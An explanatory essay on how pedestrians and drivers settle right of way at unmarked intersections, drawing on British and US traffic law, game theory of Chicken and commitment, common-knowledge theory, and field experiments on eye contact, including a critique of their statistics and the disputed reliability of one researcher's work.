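# Eye contact and yielding at unmarked intersections: how road users read a vehicle's intent

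## Who goes first at an unmarked crossing, and what a look can tell

An unmarked intersection has no light, sign or painted crossing to show who goes first. Drivers and pedestrians who arrive at the same time have to settle the order themselves, usually without speaking. Many believe they do this through eye contact, and traffic researchers have tested parts of that belief in experiments and by watching real streets. The question has become more practical with automated vehicles, which may have nobody in the driver's seat to look at.

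In an ordinary case, a pedestrian walking beside a main road stops at the kerb of a side road as a car on the main road is about to turn into it, across the pedestrian's path. One of them has to yield, which means slowing or stopping so that the other can go first. The pedestrian sees the car slow down, but every driver brakes for a corner, including one who means to turn before the pedestrian crosses. So the pedestrian looks through the windscreen for the driver's face. The driver may be looking back, checking for a gap in the oncoming traffic, or looking past the pedestrian at the far kerb.

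Lee, Madigan and colleagues (2020), in *Road users rarely use explicit communication when interacting in today's traffic*, would call this an interaction. They take the term from Markkula, Madigan and colleagues (2020), who write in *Defining interactions* that two road users interact when their behaviour makes sense as a response to the possibility that both want the same piece of road at the same time. Turns into side roads produce many interactions, and pedestrians tend to be the ones who yield. Poulter, O'Toole and Christie (2026), in *Yield decisions and perceived right-of-way at junctions*, cite British research in which drivers turning into a side road were five times as likely to force a pedestrian to yield as drivers turning out of one. Of the 405 pedestrians who died on UK roads in 2023, 30% died at a junction.

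### The law where there is no paint

"Unmarked" describes the road surface. The law may still give one party priority.

Under Rule H2 of the Highway Code, Britain's official guide to the rules of the road, drivers at a junction "should give way to pedestrians crossing or waiting to cross" the road they are turning into or out of (Highway Code, *Introduction*). The rule dates from 29 January 2022 (Highway Code, *Updates*) and extended priority to pedestrians who are waiting, since those who had already stepped out had it before. Breaking a "should" rule does not in itself lead to prosecution, though a court may use the breach as evidence of who was liable. It is a criminal offence to break a "MUST" rule, such as the requirement to give way to somebody on a zebra crossing.

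The Highway Code's *Rules for pedestrians (1 to 35)* gives conflicting advice. Rule 8 repeats that traffic should give way to a person waiting at a junction, but Rule 7, the Green Cross Code that parents are meant to teach their children, includes the instruction "If traffic is coming, let it pass." Rule 8 is more specific and presumably takes precedence at a side road, but people standing at a kerb don't compare rules that way. A driver who follows H2 and a pedestrian who follows Rule 7 will each wait for the other.

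In some American states, pedestrians have priority at unmarked crossings because the law treats them as crosswalks. Oregon's transport department (ODOT) tells drivers in its leaflet *Oregon Crosswalk Laws* (2017) that every intersection is a crosswalk, painted or not. Under Oregon Revised Statutes' *ORS 801.220*, an unmarked crosswalk is located by extending the edges of the pavement in straight lines to the pavement opposite. Pedestrians are in the crosswalk once they move any part of the body, or a cane, crutch or wheelchair, into the roadway with the intent to proceed. The driver must then stop and stay stopped until the pedestrian has cleared the driver's lane and the one next to it. Failing to stop can cost more than $250.

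Washington, the state to the north, has a similar rule. The Revised Code of Washington's *RCW 46.61.235 Crosswalks* requires drivers to stop for a pedestrian crossing in an "unmarked or marked crosswalk" who is on the driver's half of the road or within one lane of it. Pedestrians may not suddenly leave the kerb and move into the path of a car that is too close to stop. *Pedestrian laws & safety*, from the state's transport department (WSDOT), lists a few exceptions, such as intersections where an official sign forbids crossing.

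A pedestrian waiting at the kerb is therefore in a different position in London than in Portland, Oregon. In London the driver should already be giving way. In Portland the driver has a legal duty to give way, backed by a fine, but only once a foot or the tip of a cane enters the road, so the pedestrian has to start crossing to gain the right to cross. Priority doesn't depend on where anyone is looking in either city.

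### What drivers do, and the informal rules

In an observational study published in 2025, O'Toole and colleagues found that 31% of drivers turning from a main road into a side road in London followed Rule H2. Poulter and colleagues, who include O'Toole, suggest that the rest either do not know the rule or choose not to follow it.

In their own research, they showed 584 UK drivers photographs of junctions for a second and a half each, and asked how likely the drivers were to give way to the pedestrian and who had the right of way. Drivers who knew about the 2022 change gave answers more favourable to the pedestrian on both questions. These answers may not reflect how people drive, though, because they were about photographs and drivers who know the rule also know which answer sounds right.

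Scottish figures suggest that ignorance is not the whole story. In Transport Scotland's *Scottish road users awareness of Highway Code rules*, 78% agreed that drivers should give way at a junction to people crossing or waiting to cross, while drivers on the street gave way to people walking in 43.2% of the relevant interactions. (That percentage and the London one come from different counts, and the gap between them may mean nothing.)

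Many drivers don't yield even at marked crosswalks. The Washington Traffic Safety Commission's *Pedestrian-Driver Interactions* (2018) summarises a 2003 study in which a decoy pedestrian tried to cross at marked crosswalks on streets with a 25 mph limit. Before any intervention, 40% of drivers yielded in Bellingham and 26% in Olympia, although the law required all of them to. Publicity and then intensive policing raised the Bellingham figure to 63%, and it reached 74% in the week after the policing ended.

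So a pedestrian who knows the law still does not know what the next driver will do. Informal rules partly fill this gap. These are what people in a particular place expect of each other, whether or not a statute requires it. Lee and colleagues give the example of whether approaching cars in a region always yield to pedestrians. Such norms help road users predict one another, and they vary between regions and even between situations in one town. Poulter and colleagues cite Björklund and Åberg (2005) for evidence that formal traffic rules also regulate drivers' yielding, but this evidence, too, comes from drivers' own reports.

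Some British side roads have a "simple zebra", white bars across the road without the flashing beacons of a full zebra crossing. The bars create no legal requirement to stop, so a turning driver has the same advisory duty with or without them. Yet drivers in the photograph study said they were more likely to yield where the bars were present, and they were more inclined to think that the pedestrian had the right of way. Earlier work had found that people treated these crossings like full zebra crossings. This evidence suggests that the bars encourage some yielding that Rule H2 has not achieved on its own.

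### Movement, signals and glances

Someone who cannot rely on the rule has to judge the other party's intent from what they do. Implicit communication is what a road user's movement reveals, such as when a car brakes, keeps its speed or inches forward, or a pedestrian steps off the kerb. Explicit communication consists of acts meant only to tell the other person something, such as a wave, a nod or flashed headlights. The sociologist Erving Goffman described the implicit kind around 1970. As Lee and colleagues summarise his work, people on the move are sensitive to one another and keep adjusting their paths, often slightly, to avoid collision and obstruction.

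Movement has an advantage over looks and gestures as evidence of intent, because it is part of the action the other person is trying to predict. A car that has braked nearly to a halt has already done most of its yielding, whereas a driver can wave a pedestrian across and then fail to notice the cyclist coming up on the inside. Movement can also be ambiguous. WSDOT advises Washington's pedestrians that stopping at the kerb signals to drivers that they intend to cross. Stopping may signal that, but a pedestrian who has decided to let the car go first stops in the same way. Stepping out is clearer, and drivers respond to it. Poulter and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Porter and colleagues in which drivers were 1.83 times more likely to give way to a pedestrian already in a crosswalk than to one still on the pavement.

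*Eye Contact Between Pedestrians and Drivers* (2019) distinguishes looking to see from looking to communicate an intent, though both are called "eye contact". A pedestrian who turns to judge how fast a car is coming is looking to see, while one who stares at the windscreen to insist on going first is looking to signal. The driver may be unable to tell the two apart. Even when the pedestrian is only looking to see, a driver who notices the turned head has reason to think that the pedestrian knows about the car. Whether that makes the driver more or less willing to stop is far from obvious.

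Eye contact requires the pedestrian and driver to look at each other's eyes at the same time, and the pedestrian must be able to make out the driver's eyes through the glass. A researcher watching from the pavement or on video can usually record only which way the pedestrian's head is turned. According to *Eye Contact Between Pedestrians and Drivers*, earlier studies had not distinguished between a pedestrian who seeks eye contact and one who can actually see the driver or the driver's eyes.

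Computer vision research can use the term "eye contact" loosely. *Do Pedestrians Pay Attention?* (2021) treats it as something that software can detect in images of pedestrians, and describes an earlier system that classifies cropped pictures of their heads. A camera facing the pedestrian does not record the driver's eyes, so such a system can detect only that a person is looking towards the vehicle. That may be all an engineer needs to predict whether somebody is about to walk into the road, but it does not establish that two people looked at each other. The photographs that Poulter and colleagues used raise a similar issue. In half of one set the pedestrian looks over one shoulder towards the driver, and in the other half straight ahead. The researchers accurately call this factor gaze, but a hurried reader could easily report it as eye contact.

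The difference between facing a driver and making eye contact matters when advising pedestrians. If a study found that drivers stop more often for pedestrians who face them, that would be a good reason to face traffic. It would not show whether eye contact adds anything, since a turned face may work simply by signalling that the pedestrian is about to cross. Nor would it support telling pedestrians to wait for eye contact, which also requires the driver to look back.

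### The official advice to make eye contact

Road agencies in the United States and Canada have for years advised pedestrians to make eye contact with drivers before crossing, and many pedestrians believe that doing so makes crossing safe. This is true only if a driver who looks toward a pedestrian has also noticed them, understands that they want to cross, is willing to yield, and then stops the car. Agencies differ in how many of these conditions they say a look confirms.

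The more cautious safety advice presents eye contact only as a way for pedestrians to check that drivers have seen them. NHTSA's *Pedestrian Safety*, a 2020 page from the US federal road-safety agency, advised pedestrians to make eye contact with approaching drivers "to make sure you are seen". Lee and colleagues quote almost the same phrase from California's motor vehicle department in 2015, and similar advice from Arizona and Alberta. The Pedestrian and Bicycle Information Center's *Safety Tips for Pedestrians* advises pedestrians to make eye contact with drivers and not "just look at the vehicle", a distinction that researchers have not always made.

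Alberta RCMP (2023) went further, telling pedestrians that catching a driver's eye "ensures" that the driver has seen them and knows they mean to cross. The City of Fort Saskatchewan, in the same province, went further still. It painted prompts on the pavement before major crosswalks, and its slogan is "When Eyes Lock, It's Safe to Walk". An earlier Alberta campaign, covered in the Gateway Gazette's *It's Safer to Walk When Eyes Lock*, used only the word "safer". The word "safe" is accurate only if a driver who has seen a pedestrian will also stop.

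Other agencies pair eye contact with something easier to check, which is whether the car has stopped. NHTSA currently advises pedestrians to make eye contact "when possible" and to wait for a clear, complete stop before crossing. It also tells children that if they can't see the driver, the driver can't see them. The Government of Ontario's *Pedestrian safety* page, which deals with marked crossings, likewise advises people to hold out a hand and make eye contact before stepping onto the road, and to cross only when the driver has fully stopped. A pedestrian who follows this kind of advice but misreads the driver's face can still go by whether the car has stopped. The thirty-five British rules for pedestrians don't call for eye contact. They advise people to cross where drivers can see them and, at any marked crossing, to check that the traffic has stopped.

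In 2018, the Washington Traffic Safety Commission suggested that conflicts and crashes "could decrease significantly" if pedestrians used cues such as eye contact more often and drivers got used to responding. It described the idea as "largely unexplored".

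## Why looking away can win the right of way: Schelling and the game of Chicken

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Thomas Schelling, an American economist who worked on bargaining and nuclear strategy, observed that people can gain by being visibly unable to receive a message. This suggests that avoiding eye contact can sometimes help a road user, although road-safety campaigns assume that seeking it helps. A driver might stare straight ahead, for example, or a pedestrian might step out while reading a phone. Whether this works depends on what each side stands to lose.

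### The crossing as Chicken

Game theorists call a situation Chicken when two people each want the other to yield and both do worst if neither does. The name comes from a contest between drivers. The encyclopedia article *Chicken (game)* quotes the philosopher Bertrand Russell's description of two very fast cars heading towards each other along a white line, with disaster ahead unless somebody swerves. He compared the contest to nuclear brinkmanship. Pedestrians and drivers rarely want to prove anything to each other, but they can rank the possible outcomes in the same way.

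In this example, a person who yields loses 1 point for the delay, even if the other person also yields. A person who goes first loses nothing, and if they crash, each loses 100. The table gives the pedestrian's loss first and the driver's second.

| | Driver yields | Driver goes |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian yields | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Pedestrian goes | 0, 1 | 100, 100 |

Two of the four outcomes are stable, meaning that neither person could do better by changing course alone. If the driver goes and the pedestrian yields, the pedestrian loses 1 but would lose 100 by stepping out, while the driver loses nothing but would lose 1 by stopping. The same holds with the roles swapped. When both yield, either could avoid losing 1 by going, and when both go, either could cut their loss from 100 to 1 by stopping. So one of them should go first, but each would prefer to be that person, and the losses don't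 determine who it should be.

Two strangers with nothing else to go on might choose at random. This also has a stable form, called the mixed equilibrium. If the driver goes with probability *p*, a pedestrian who steps out loses 100*p* on average and a pedestrian who waits loses 1. These losses are equal when *p* is 1/100, so the pedestrian then has no reason to prefer either choice. The same calculation for the driver shows that the pedestrian must also go with probability 1/100. Both then yield about 98% of the time (0.99 × 0.99), exactly one goes a little under 2% of the time, and both go, and crash, once in 10,000 encounters.

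This is a poor way to run a crossing, because each person loses 1 on average, the same as if they always yielded. Almost all of the loss comes from standoffs in which both people wait. A fixed order would be better for one person and no worse for the other, who would always wait and still lose 1.

The mixed equilibrium also gives a strange prediction when the stakes are unequal, as they are between a pedestrian and a driver. Suppose a crash costs the pedestrian 10,000 and still costs the driver 100. The pedestrian is indifferent only if the driver goes once in 10,000 times, while the driver is indifferent if the pedestrian goes once in 100. So the pedestrian, who has more to lose, goes a hundred times as often as the driver. Real streets don't work this way. Most of the turning drivers whom O'Toole and colleagues watched in London did not give way, which looks much more like the stable outcome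 in which the car goes first, at least as a general habit.

Real crossings also unfold over several seconds. INFORMS (2011) published a column that treats Chicken as a series of decisions, one for each second as the cars approach each other, and researchers have since tested a step-by-step version with drivers and pedestrians. The single-decision game is enough to show what a signal can do.

### A signal that both can see

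Suppose a coin toss that both people can see decides who goes, the pedestrian on heads and the driver on tails. When it lands heads, the driver expects the pedestrian to step out, so the driver would lose 100 by going and loses only 1 by yielding. The pedestrian expects the driver to wait, so the pedestrian loses nothing by going. Neither has a reason to disobey the coin, even though nobody enforces it. Standoffs and crashes disappear, and over many crossings each person loses 1/2 on average instead of 1. Game theorists call this a correlated equilibrium. The coin only picks one of the two stable outcomes and doesn't change the losses in the table.

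A signal can coordinate drivers even if it is unfair to some of them. In Schelling's example, a bystander jumps into a jammed intersection and starts directing the cars. Drivers obey, though the bystander has no authority, because even those who get the worst of it are better off than they were in the jam. By the same reasoning, Schelling says, the white line down the middle of a road could sit well off centre before drivers on the narrow side found it worth ignoring.

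The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker told Yascha Mounk in an interview that when a game has two stable outcomes, arbitrary symbols and historical accidents can decide between them. Biologists call Chicken the Hawk-Dove game, and animals sometimes settle it by letting whichever arrived first keep the prize. Many drivers follow a similar convention at junctions, where whoever arrives first goes first.

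A signal stops working if the two people read it differently. Suppose the pedestrian sees heads, but there is a probability *e* that the driver saw tails. The average loss from stepping out is 100*e*, which is better than waiting only if *e* is below 1/100. A pedestrian who takes a driver's look to mean "you go" should therefore be more than 99% sure that the driver will wait. If the loss from a crash is 10,000, the pedestrian should be more than 99.99% sure. It is hard to be that sure from a glance.

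### Commitment and the last clear chance

One person can also decide alone who goes first, by making it plain that they will go whatever the other does. This is commitment, which means visibly giving up the option to yield so that the other must. Schelling worked out the idea in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his *Arms and Influence* (1966) that is mainly about how the United States could persuade the Soviet Union that it would fight for distant allies. His basic example is an army that burns the bridge behind it. The enemy might have advanced in the hope that the army would run, but once the army can't run, the enemy has to decide what to do about an opponent that is bound to resist.

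In one of the chapter's traffic examples, Schelling observes that people walk against the lights on busy streets, "deterring trucks by walking in front of them". The truck would do far more damage to the pedestrian than the reverse, but this matters little because the driver does not want to kill anybody. In a footnote on protesters who lie down in front of trains and bulldozers, Schelling explains more exactly when this works. If the machine can stop more quickly than the person on the ground can get out of the way, there comes a moment when only the operator can prevent the bloodshed, and from then on the threat is fully credible.

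Schelling calls this position the "last clear chance", a term from accident law. Under that doctrine, a person who could still have avoided a collision when the other person no longer could is responsible for it. Schelling argues that when both sides dread the collision, the advantage often goes to whoever arranges things to their liking and leaves the last clear chance to the other.

For most of an ordinary approach, the car has this advantage without its driver doing anything. A pedestrian on the kerb can still choose to stay there at the last instant. A car at 30 mph needs about 23 metres to stop, by the Highway Code's figures, and covers that distance in 1.7 seconds. Once the car is closer than that, the driver cannot stop in time, and only the pedestrian can prevent a crash. A pedestrian who is already in front of a stationary or crawling car has the advantage instead.

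Schelling describes that reversed position later in *Arms and Influence*, where he says that people play Chicken at intersections and gives the example of a woman who pushes a stroller in front of a stopped car. She is safe "as long as she sees the driver watching her". Her move is a commitment, because the driver now has to stay put or run her over. She looks at the driver to check that they are aware of it, and doesn't need their permission. She also doesn't need the driver to notice her looking, so even here she relies on the driver's gaze and not, strictly, on eye contact.

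### How looking away hands over the last chance

The driver in front of the stroller loses because they are looking. Schelling had already explained why being unreachable can be an advantage, in a section of *The Strategy of Conflict* called "Communication and Its Destruction". If a couple are arguing by telephone about where to have dinner, one of them can win by naming a restaurant and hanging up, because the other must then go there or eat alone. A threat likewise fails if it cannot reach its target, as when a parent threatens a child who is crying too loudly to hear.

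Schelling gives several examples of people gaining an advantage by avoiding eye contact. Soldiers facing a riot should behave as if no message could get through to them, and "must catch no one's eye", because a crowd can't intimidate people it can't reach. At a busy intersection where a policeman is directing traffic, a driver who evidently sees his signal and ignores it is insubordinate, and the policeman has to act. If the driver avoids looking and takes somebody else's right of way, the policeman may think the driver merely stupid and have little reason to write a ticket. It can also suit a busy policeman to appear not to have noticed a driver who plainly disobeyed.

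The same reasoning applies to a driver about to turn across a pedestrian's path. If the two have looked at each other, the pedestrian knows that the driver could brake and would rather brake than crash, since braking means a loss of 1 and crashing a loss of 100. Stepping out then has a fair chance of working. But a driver who looks only at the road ahead will not see the pedestrian step off the kerb, so the pedestrian has to assume the car won't stop. The pedestrian now has the last clear chance to avoid a crash, and would lose 1 by waiting or 100 by going. The pedestrian therefore waits, and the driver goes first without having made any gesture.

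The inattention does not have to be very convincing. Let *b* be the pedestrian's estimate of the probability that the driver hasn't seen them, and assume that a driver who hasn't seen them will keep going and one who is pretending will brake. The expected loss is 100*b* from stepping out and 1 from waiting, so waiting is better whenever *b* is above 1/100. A pedestrian who is 98% sure that the driver is bluffing should still wait.

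In theory, a pedestrian can use the same tactic. Drivers who see someone walk into the road looking at a phone know that the person will not stop for them, so they must brake or risk killing the person. A 1975 experiment on pedestrians who did not look at approaching cars offers evidence on whether drivers respond this way.

### Where the tactic fails

Looking away works only if the other person is looking. Schelling points out that someone who makes a threat without knowing that the other side can't receive it may have to carry it out, which harms both. A pedestrian who walks out with lowered eyes is in this position if the driver is also looking down. If the pedestrian loses 1 by yielding and 100 in a collision, walking out makes sense only when the chance that the driver fails to stop is below 1/100. A pedestrian loses far more than a driver when a bluff fails, and if that loss is 10,000,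 the chance must be below 1/10,000.

The person who uses the tactic also has trouble checking whether it is safe. Someone truly absorbed in a phone cannot know whether the driver has noticed, while someone pretending can sneak a look, but a driver who sees it no longer has much reason to believe they are inattentive. Schelling's soldiers face a similar problem because they have to show that they are out of reach, and showing this is itself a kind of communication.

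A driver who sees the pedestrian and believes they aren't looking must still have room to stop. A person who steps out without looking, 15 metres ahead of a car doing 30 mph, leaves the driver no last clear chance to avoid hitting them. Washington's crosswalk law forbids pedestrians from stepping out when a car is too close to stop.

The main difficulty arises when both people know the trick, because each must then choose whether to look. If only one looks, that person yields and loses 1, while the other loses nothing. If neither looks, they crash and lose 100 each. If both look, they are back in the original game, where each loses 1 on average when they choose at random. These losses match the table above, with "doesn't look" in place of "goes". Refusing to look is therefore another game of Chicken, played a few seconds earlier, with the same two stable outcomes and the same one-in-10,000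 chance of a crash. It favours the person who looks away first, and only if the other is still looking.

### Eye contact as common knowledge

In another line of theory, people want eye contact because it lets them act together. The theory centres on common knowledge, which two people have when each knows something, knows that the other knows it, and so on without end. Chwe (2001), in *Rational Ritual*, gives the example of two colleagues at opposite ends of a packed bus. A friend on the pavement shouts an invitation to join her for a drink, and each colleague wants to get off only if the other does. A colleague who hears the shout but can't tell whether the other heard it stays on. So does one who sees the other look up but doesn't know whether the other saw them notice. If the two are looking at each other when the friend shouts, each knows that the other heard, knows that the other knows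 this, and so on, and they both get off.

Chwe's colleagues each want to do what the other does, but at a crossing, a driver and a pedestrian each want to go only if the other doesn't. Chwe explicitly excludes problems of this kind from his argument, so his account only partly applies here. When a driver and a pedestrian make eye contact, it becomes common knowledge that each has seen the other, and neither can then win by seeming not to have noticed. But eye contact doesn't settle who goes. Both know that both are able to stop, and there are still two stable outcomes, one in which the driver goes and the pedestrian waits, and one in which the pedestrian goes and the driver waits.

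Eye contact does change the meaning of the driver's next move. Both people know that a driver who nods or brakes has agreed to wait, and that one who holds the pedestrian's eye and keeps turning has refused. Schelling's policeman is in the same situation, since he can overlook a driver who hasn't seen the signal but not one who has plainly seen it.

This suggests how a look could win the pedestrian the right of way. Suppose the driver knows that the Highway Code advises giving way, and loses 2, in shame or fear of a complaint, by openly ignoring a person whose eye they have just met. The driver now loses at least 2 by going first and only 1 by yielding, so they should yield whatever the pedestrian does, and the crossing is no longer a game of Chicken. If the driver loses only half a unit through shame, they are still better off going whenever they expect the pedestrian to wait. On this account,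 eye contact should help most where drivers accept that the pedestrian has priority, and do little where neither party feels entitled to it. It also explains why a driver who means to go first would rather not look.

In *When Everyone Knows That Everyone Knows*, Pinker (2025) distinguishes common knowledge from reciprocal knowledge, in which two people spy on each other through keyholes and neither knows that the other has seen them. He argues that common knowledge brings obligations, and that people often pretend not to know things in order to escape them. Chwe gives the example of a hotel butler who walks in on a naked woman and says loudly, "Pardon me, sir." In the podcast interview *Steven Pinker on Coordination, Common Knowledge, and the Retreat of Liberal Enlightenment*, Pinker mentions norms about who yields at an intersection and then calls eye contact "crucial".

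Some psychologists go further and treat a certain kind of look as a promise. Siposova and colleagues, in *Communicative eye contact signals a commitment to cooperate*, start from the idea that a person who tells a partner what they intend to do, and gets an acknowledgement, is committed to doing it. The partner then has a right to protest if they don't. A driver who commits in this sense takes on an obligation to yield. This is nearly the reverse of commitment in Schelling's sense, where the driver gives up the ability to yield. A pedestrian may also mistake a look for a promise when the driver was only checking the kerb.

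*Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge* (De Freitas, Huang and Pinker, 2026) gives partial evidence of how readily people draw such conclusions. Participants read short stories about two people who learn of the same event. In one, Edward and his neighbour Sally both see a car crash right in front of them. In another, Sally hears about the crash from a roommate, who also tells her that Edward saw it. When the characters had witnessed an event together, participants' average confidence was 76.2% in attributing two layers of "she knows that he knows" and 72.5% in attributing six.

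When only one character knew about the other's knowledge, participants still mistakenly judged 23.3% of the time that beliefs of any depth were justified. The stories were not about right of way, but a pedestrian at a kerb would make the same dangerous error by assuming that a driver whose face they have seen has also seen them.

Harvey Lederman argued in 2018 that nobody can have common knowledge with infinitely many layers. What people learn from looking is slightly imprecise, each must also allow for the other's imprecision, and these allowances add up with every layer until nothing is left. Nagel (2024) discusses this philosophical objection in *Common knowledge and its limits* and replies that people don't build common knowledge layer by layer, and that two-way signals such as eye contact join them in a single shared state of knowing.

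Pedestrians can cross without settling that question, because they need to be only about 99% sure that the driver will wait. One or two layers of knowledge about what the other person knows may be enough. The woman with the stroller needs only to know that the driver has seen her. A pedestrian waiting for an invitation needs somewhat more, because the driver must also know that the pedestrian has seen the invitation.

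### Goffman on glances between strangers

Erving Goffman (1971) drew similar distinctions in *The Individual as a Unit* after watching people in American streets. He treats a pedestrian as the pilot of a vehicle with a very thin shell of clothes and skin. Pilots of all kinds show where they are going by the direction and firmness of their movement, and Goffman says this commits them to going there. Oncoming walkers usually glance at each other briefly from three or four paving squares away, then stop paying attention because the glance has shown that they won't collide.

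When that is not enough, a walker can wait until the other person is looking and then conspicuously start along a path. They can check that the other has noticed by meeting their eyes or seeing which way they are looking. Like the woman with the stroller, the walker relies on the other person to act safely once they have seen what is happening. If doubt remains, one of them signals a proposal and the other agrees. Goffman adds that people usually accept a proposal that gives them a slight advantage. In terms of Chicken, a driver who waves a pedestrian across is easier to believe than a pedestrian who tries to wave a driver to a halt, because the driver is offering to wait.

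Goffman thought that roads were more competitive than pavements. Walkers can twist aside at the last moment, and a bump does little harm, so they meet without much of the danger in Chicken. Drivers have more to lose from a collision, but they can easily avoid a confrontation by staying in the car, looking straight ahead and moving off when traffic allows. This is close to Schelling's tactic, though Goffman presents it more as a way to escape an angry driver than as a way to get through a junction first.

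Strangers also look away for a reason that has nothing to do with winning, in a pattern that Goffman called civil inattention in *Behavior in Public Places* (1963). As Hirschauer (2005) summarises it in *On Doing Being a Stranger*, strangers who pass on a pavement give each other one quick, open glance at a distance, then lower their eyes until they pass. They glance to acknowledge each other and lower their eyes to show that they want nothing from each other.

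A driver who looks away from a pedestrian may be doing this after already seeing them. A pedestrian who missed the first glance can't tell whether the driver looked away out of politeness, is bluffing, or never looked. At the odds worked out above, even a small chance that the driver never looked is reason enough to wait.

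## Whether drivers stop for a pedestrian who looks at them: three experiments

By Schelling's reasoning, a pedestrian who steps out without looking should get more drivers to give way. Road-safety campaigns advise the opposite. Three experiments have tested this directly, with conflicting results. In 1975 drivers slowed more for pedestrians who did not look at them, but in 2015 more drivers stopped for pedestrians who did. In 2026 drivers who judged photographs gave almost the same answers whether or not the pedestrian was looking at them.

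### Stepping out without looking

Katz, Zaidel and Elgrishi (1975) sent trained pedestrians to start crossing in front of ordinary drivers, and measured how much each approaching car changed speed. They varied whether the crossing was marked, how far away the car was, how fast it was coming, whether the pedestrian looked at it, and whether one person or a group was crossing. They tested every combination of these factors (a complete factorial design), so the pedestrians who looked met the same mixture of speeds, distances and crossings as those who did not. They ran 960 trials across two sites.

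In *Conditions that influence drivers’ yielding behaviour* (Bourquin, Wall Emerson and colleagues, 2017), the pedestrians in the looking trials watched the oncoming car and tried to meet the driver's eye. In the other trials, they pretended to be busy with a wallet or a paper, then started walking while looking straight ahead at the far side.

Drivers slowed or stopped more when the pedestrian did not look at them. The difference was statistically significant at only one of the two sites, but was in the same direction at the other. Drivers also slowed more at marked crossings, for groups of pedestrians, when they were further away and when they were already going slowly. Women and older drivers slowed more than other drivers.

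Schelling's idea of commitment predicts this result, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. The pedestrians who did not look also had a wallet in their hands and set off without warning, so drivers may have reacted to the wallet or to the surprise. The researchers also measured changes in speed, and a driver who slows from 50 to 40 km/h but still passes in front of the pedestrian has been careful without yielding.

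The experiment also does not show that looking away is safe. The trained pedestrians only had to start crossing, so they could stop if a car kept coming. A real pedestrian who is not looking cannot do this, and needs nearly every driver to stop. Drivers could slow more on average even if a few did not slow at all.

### Staring at drivers in France

Forty years later, Nicolas Guéguen, Sébastien Meineri and Chloé Eyssartier (2015) published *A pedestrian's stare and drivers' stopping behavior*. Four student helpers, two men and two women, waited at the kerb at four marked crossings on city streets. In the staring trials, the helper looked at the driver's face until the car stopped or drove past. In the other trials, the helper looked above the driver's head. If the car stopped, the helper crossed, walked on for ten seconds and came back to start again. Each helper tested ten drivers one way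 before switching to the other, and the team recorded 2,560 drivers in all.

When the helper stared at drivers, 67.7% of them stopped, compared with 55.1% when the helper looked over their heads. Bourquin and colleagues and a French questionnaire study, *Eye image effect in the context of pedestrian safety* (2022), both give 55.1% as the share who stopped. *Safe Crossings*, a summary for general readers from the Association for Psychological Science, instead reports that about 55% of drivers did *not* stop when there was no eye contact.

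Two other figures in the Association's summary show that the 55.1% are drivers who stopped. Drivers stopped for 65% of the female pedestrians and 58% of the male ones, so the overall rate must lie between 58% and 65%. Since the helpers switched after every ten drivers, about half the drivers should have met a stare. If 55.1% of the rest stopped, the overall rate is 61.4%, which is within that range. If 55.1% of the rest drove on, the overall rate is about 56%, which is lower than the rate for either sex of pedestrian.

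(The questionnaire study makes a mistake of its own by calling the crossings unmarked. That would make the experiment more relevant to unmarked intersections than it is.)

The two groups differ by 12.6 percentage points. With 1,280 drivers in each, the standard error is √(0.677 × 0.323 / 1,280 + 0.551 × 0.449 / 1,280), or 1.9 points, so the 95% interval runs from about 9 to 16 points.

This interval is too narrow, because the formula treats the 2,560 drivers as independent, although each met one of the same four helpers at one of the same four places. Drivers who meet the same helper within a few minutes share the weather, the traffic and any peculiarities of that helper's stare. If staring raised the stopping rate by 5 points for one helper, 10 for the second, 15 for the third and 20 for the fourth, the average would still be about 12.5. But there would be only four numbers from which to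 estimate the effect of a fifth person's stare, and an interval calculated from them would run from about 2 to 23 points. Testing another thousand drivers with the same helpers would hardly narrow it.

A later experiment suggests that such variation is large. In 2016 Guéguen and colleagues compared pedestrians who sought eye contact with a smile and pedestrians who sought it with a neutral face. *Eye image effect in the context of pedestrian safety* reports that 62.9% of drivers stopped for the smile and 50.1% for the neutral face. The neutral-faced pedestrians behaved much like the staring pedestrians of 2015, for whom 67.7% of drivers had stopped. That 17.6-point difference is larger than the effect of the stare.

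It is also unclear what the drivers could see. Both kinds of pedestrian faced the car. From 20 metres away, looking at the roof of the car and looking half a metre above it differ by less than a degree and a half. Perhaps people notice even that small a difference when someone might be looking at them. But the helpers always knew which part they were playing, and someone trying to stop a car by staring may also stand a little straighter or nearer the kerb.

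### What journals have decided about Guéguen's papers

Researchers have disputed Guéguen's work for about a decade, which affects how much trust the stare experiment deserves. In 2017 Nick Brown and James Heathers, two researchers who look for errors and unlikely data in published papers, released a report criticizing ten of Guéguen's studies. Darnon and Klein (2019), the chief editors of the *International Review of Social Psychology*, then asked for an investigation of six papers in their journal. Guéguen's university cleared him of wrongdoing in 2019.

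According to Retraction Watch's *Five studies from “Bust Size and Hitchhiking” author retracted* (2025), in 2020 one journal withdrew a paper on men who carry guitar cases, in 2022 another withdrew one on women who wear red, and in February 2025 *Perceptual and Motor Skills* withdrew five more. Its editors cited implausible methods, a lack of ethics approval and consent, and data that were "implausible" or "incorrectly analyzed". One of the five, from 2008, reported two field experiments on women's eye contact and men's later interest in them.

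None of these decisions concerns the pedestrian experiment, which appeared in *Safety Science*. Nor was it one of the ten papers that Brown and Heathers examined in their report, since those all came out before 2015, according to Retraction Watch's *Bust size and hitchhiking author earns five expressions of concern* (2023). Brown has told Retraction Watch that the same problem affects dozens of Guéguen's papers, "perhaps even a hundred or more", but this general charge doesn't show that anything is wrong with this experiment.

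Still, the retracted papers reported the same kind of research, in which student helpers approach strangers in the street and count their responses. Readers have reason to want an independent replication of the stare result before relying on it. The 2016 smile study is not independent, because Guéguen was an author of that too.

### Beijing and Michigan

Two other teams have run similar experiments. Ren, Jiang and Wang (2016), in *Analysis of the Influence of Pedestrians’ eye Contact on Drivers’ Comfort Boundary*, watched 3,000 drivers on a two-lane road in Beijing with a limit of 40 km/h. A student stood at the roadside and either tried to meet the driver's eye until the car had passed or looked above the car. For safety, the student never crossed. The researchers marked the road every five metres so they could time each car between marks and work out where it began to slow.

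Drivers began slowing earlier when the student looked at them. By Ren and colleagues' counts, about 48% were already slowing at 30 metres or more, against 25% when the student looked above the car. The researchers also calculated each car's time to collision, the number of seconds it would need to reach the pedestrian at its current speed. The median when drivers began slowing was 3.48 seconds with eye contact and 3.24 without, a difference of about 2 metres at 9 metres per second. One passage swaps the two medians, but the distances fit the order given here.

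Ren and colleagues report a *t* value of −0.104 as significant at about the 2% level, but chance alone would usually produce a *t* that small in a sample of this size. The counts differ by far too much for chance to explain, so the mistake is probably in the table and not in the finding.

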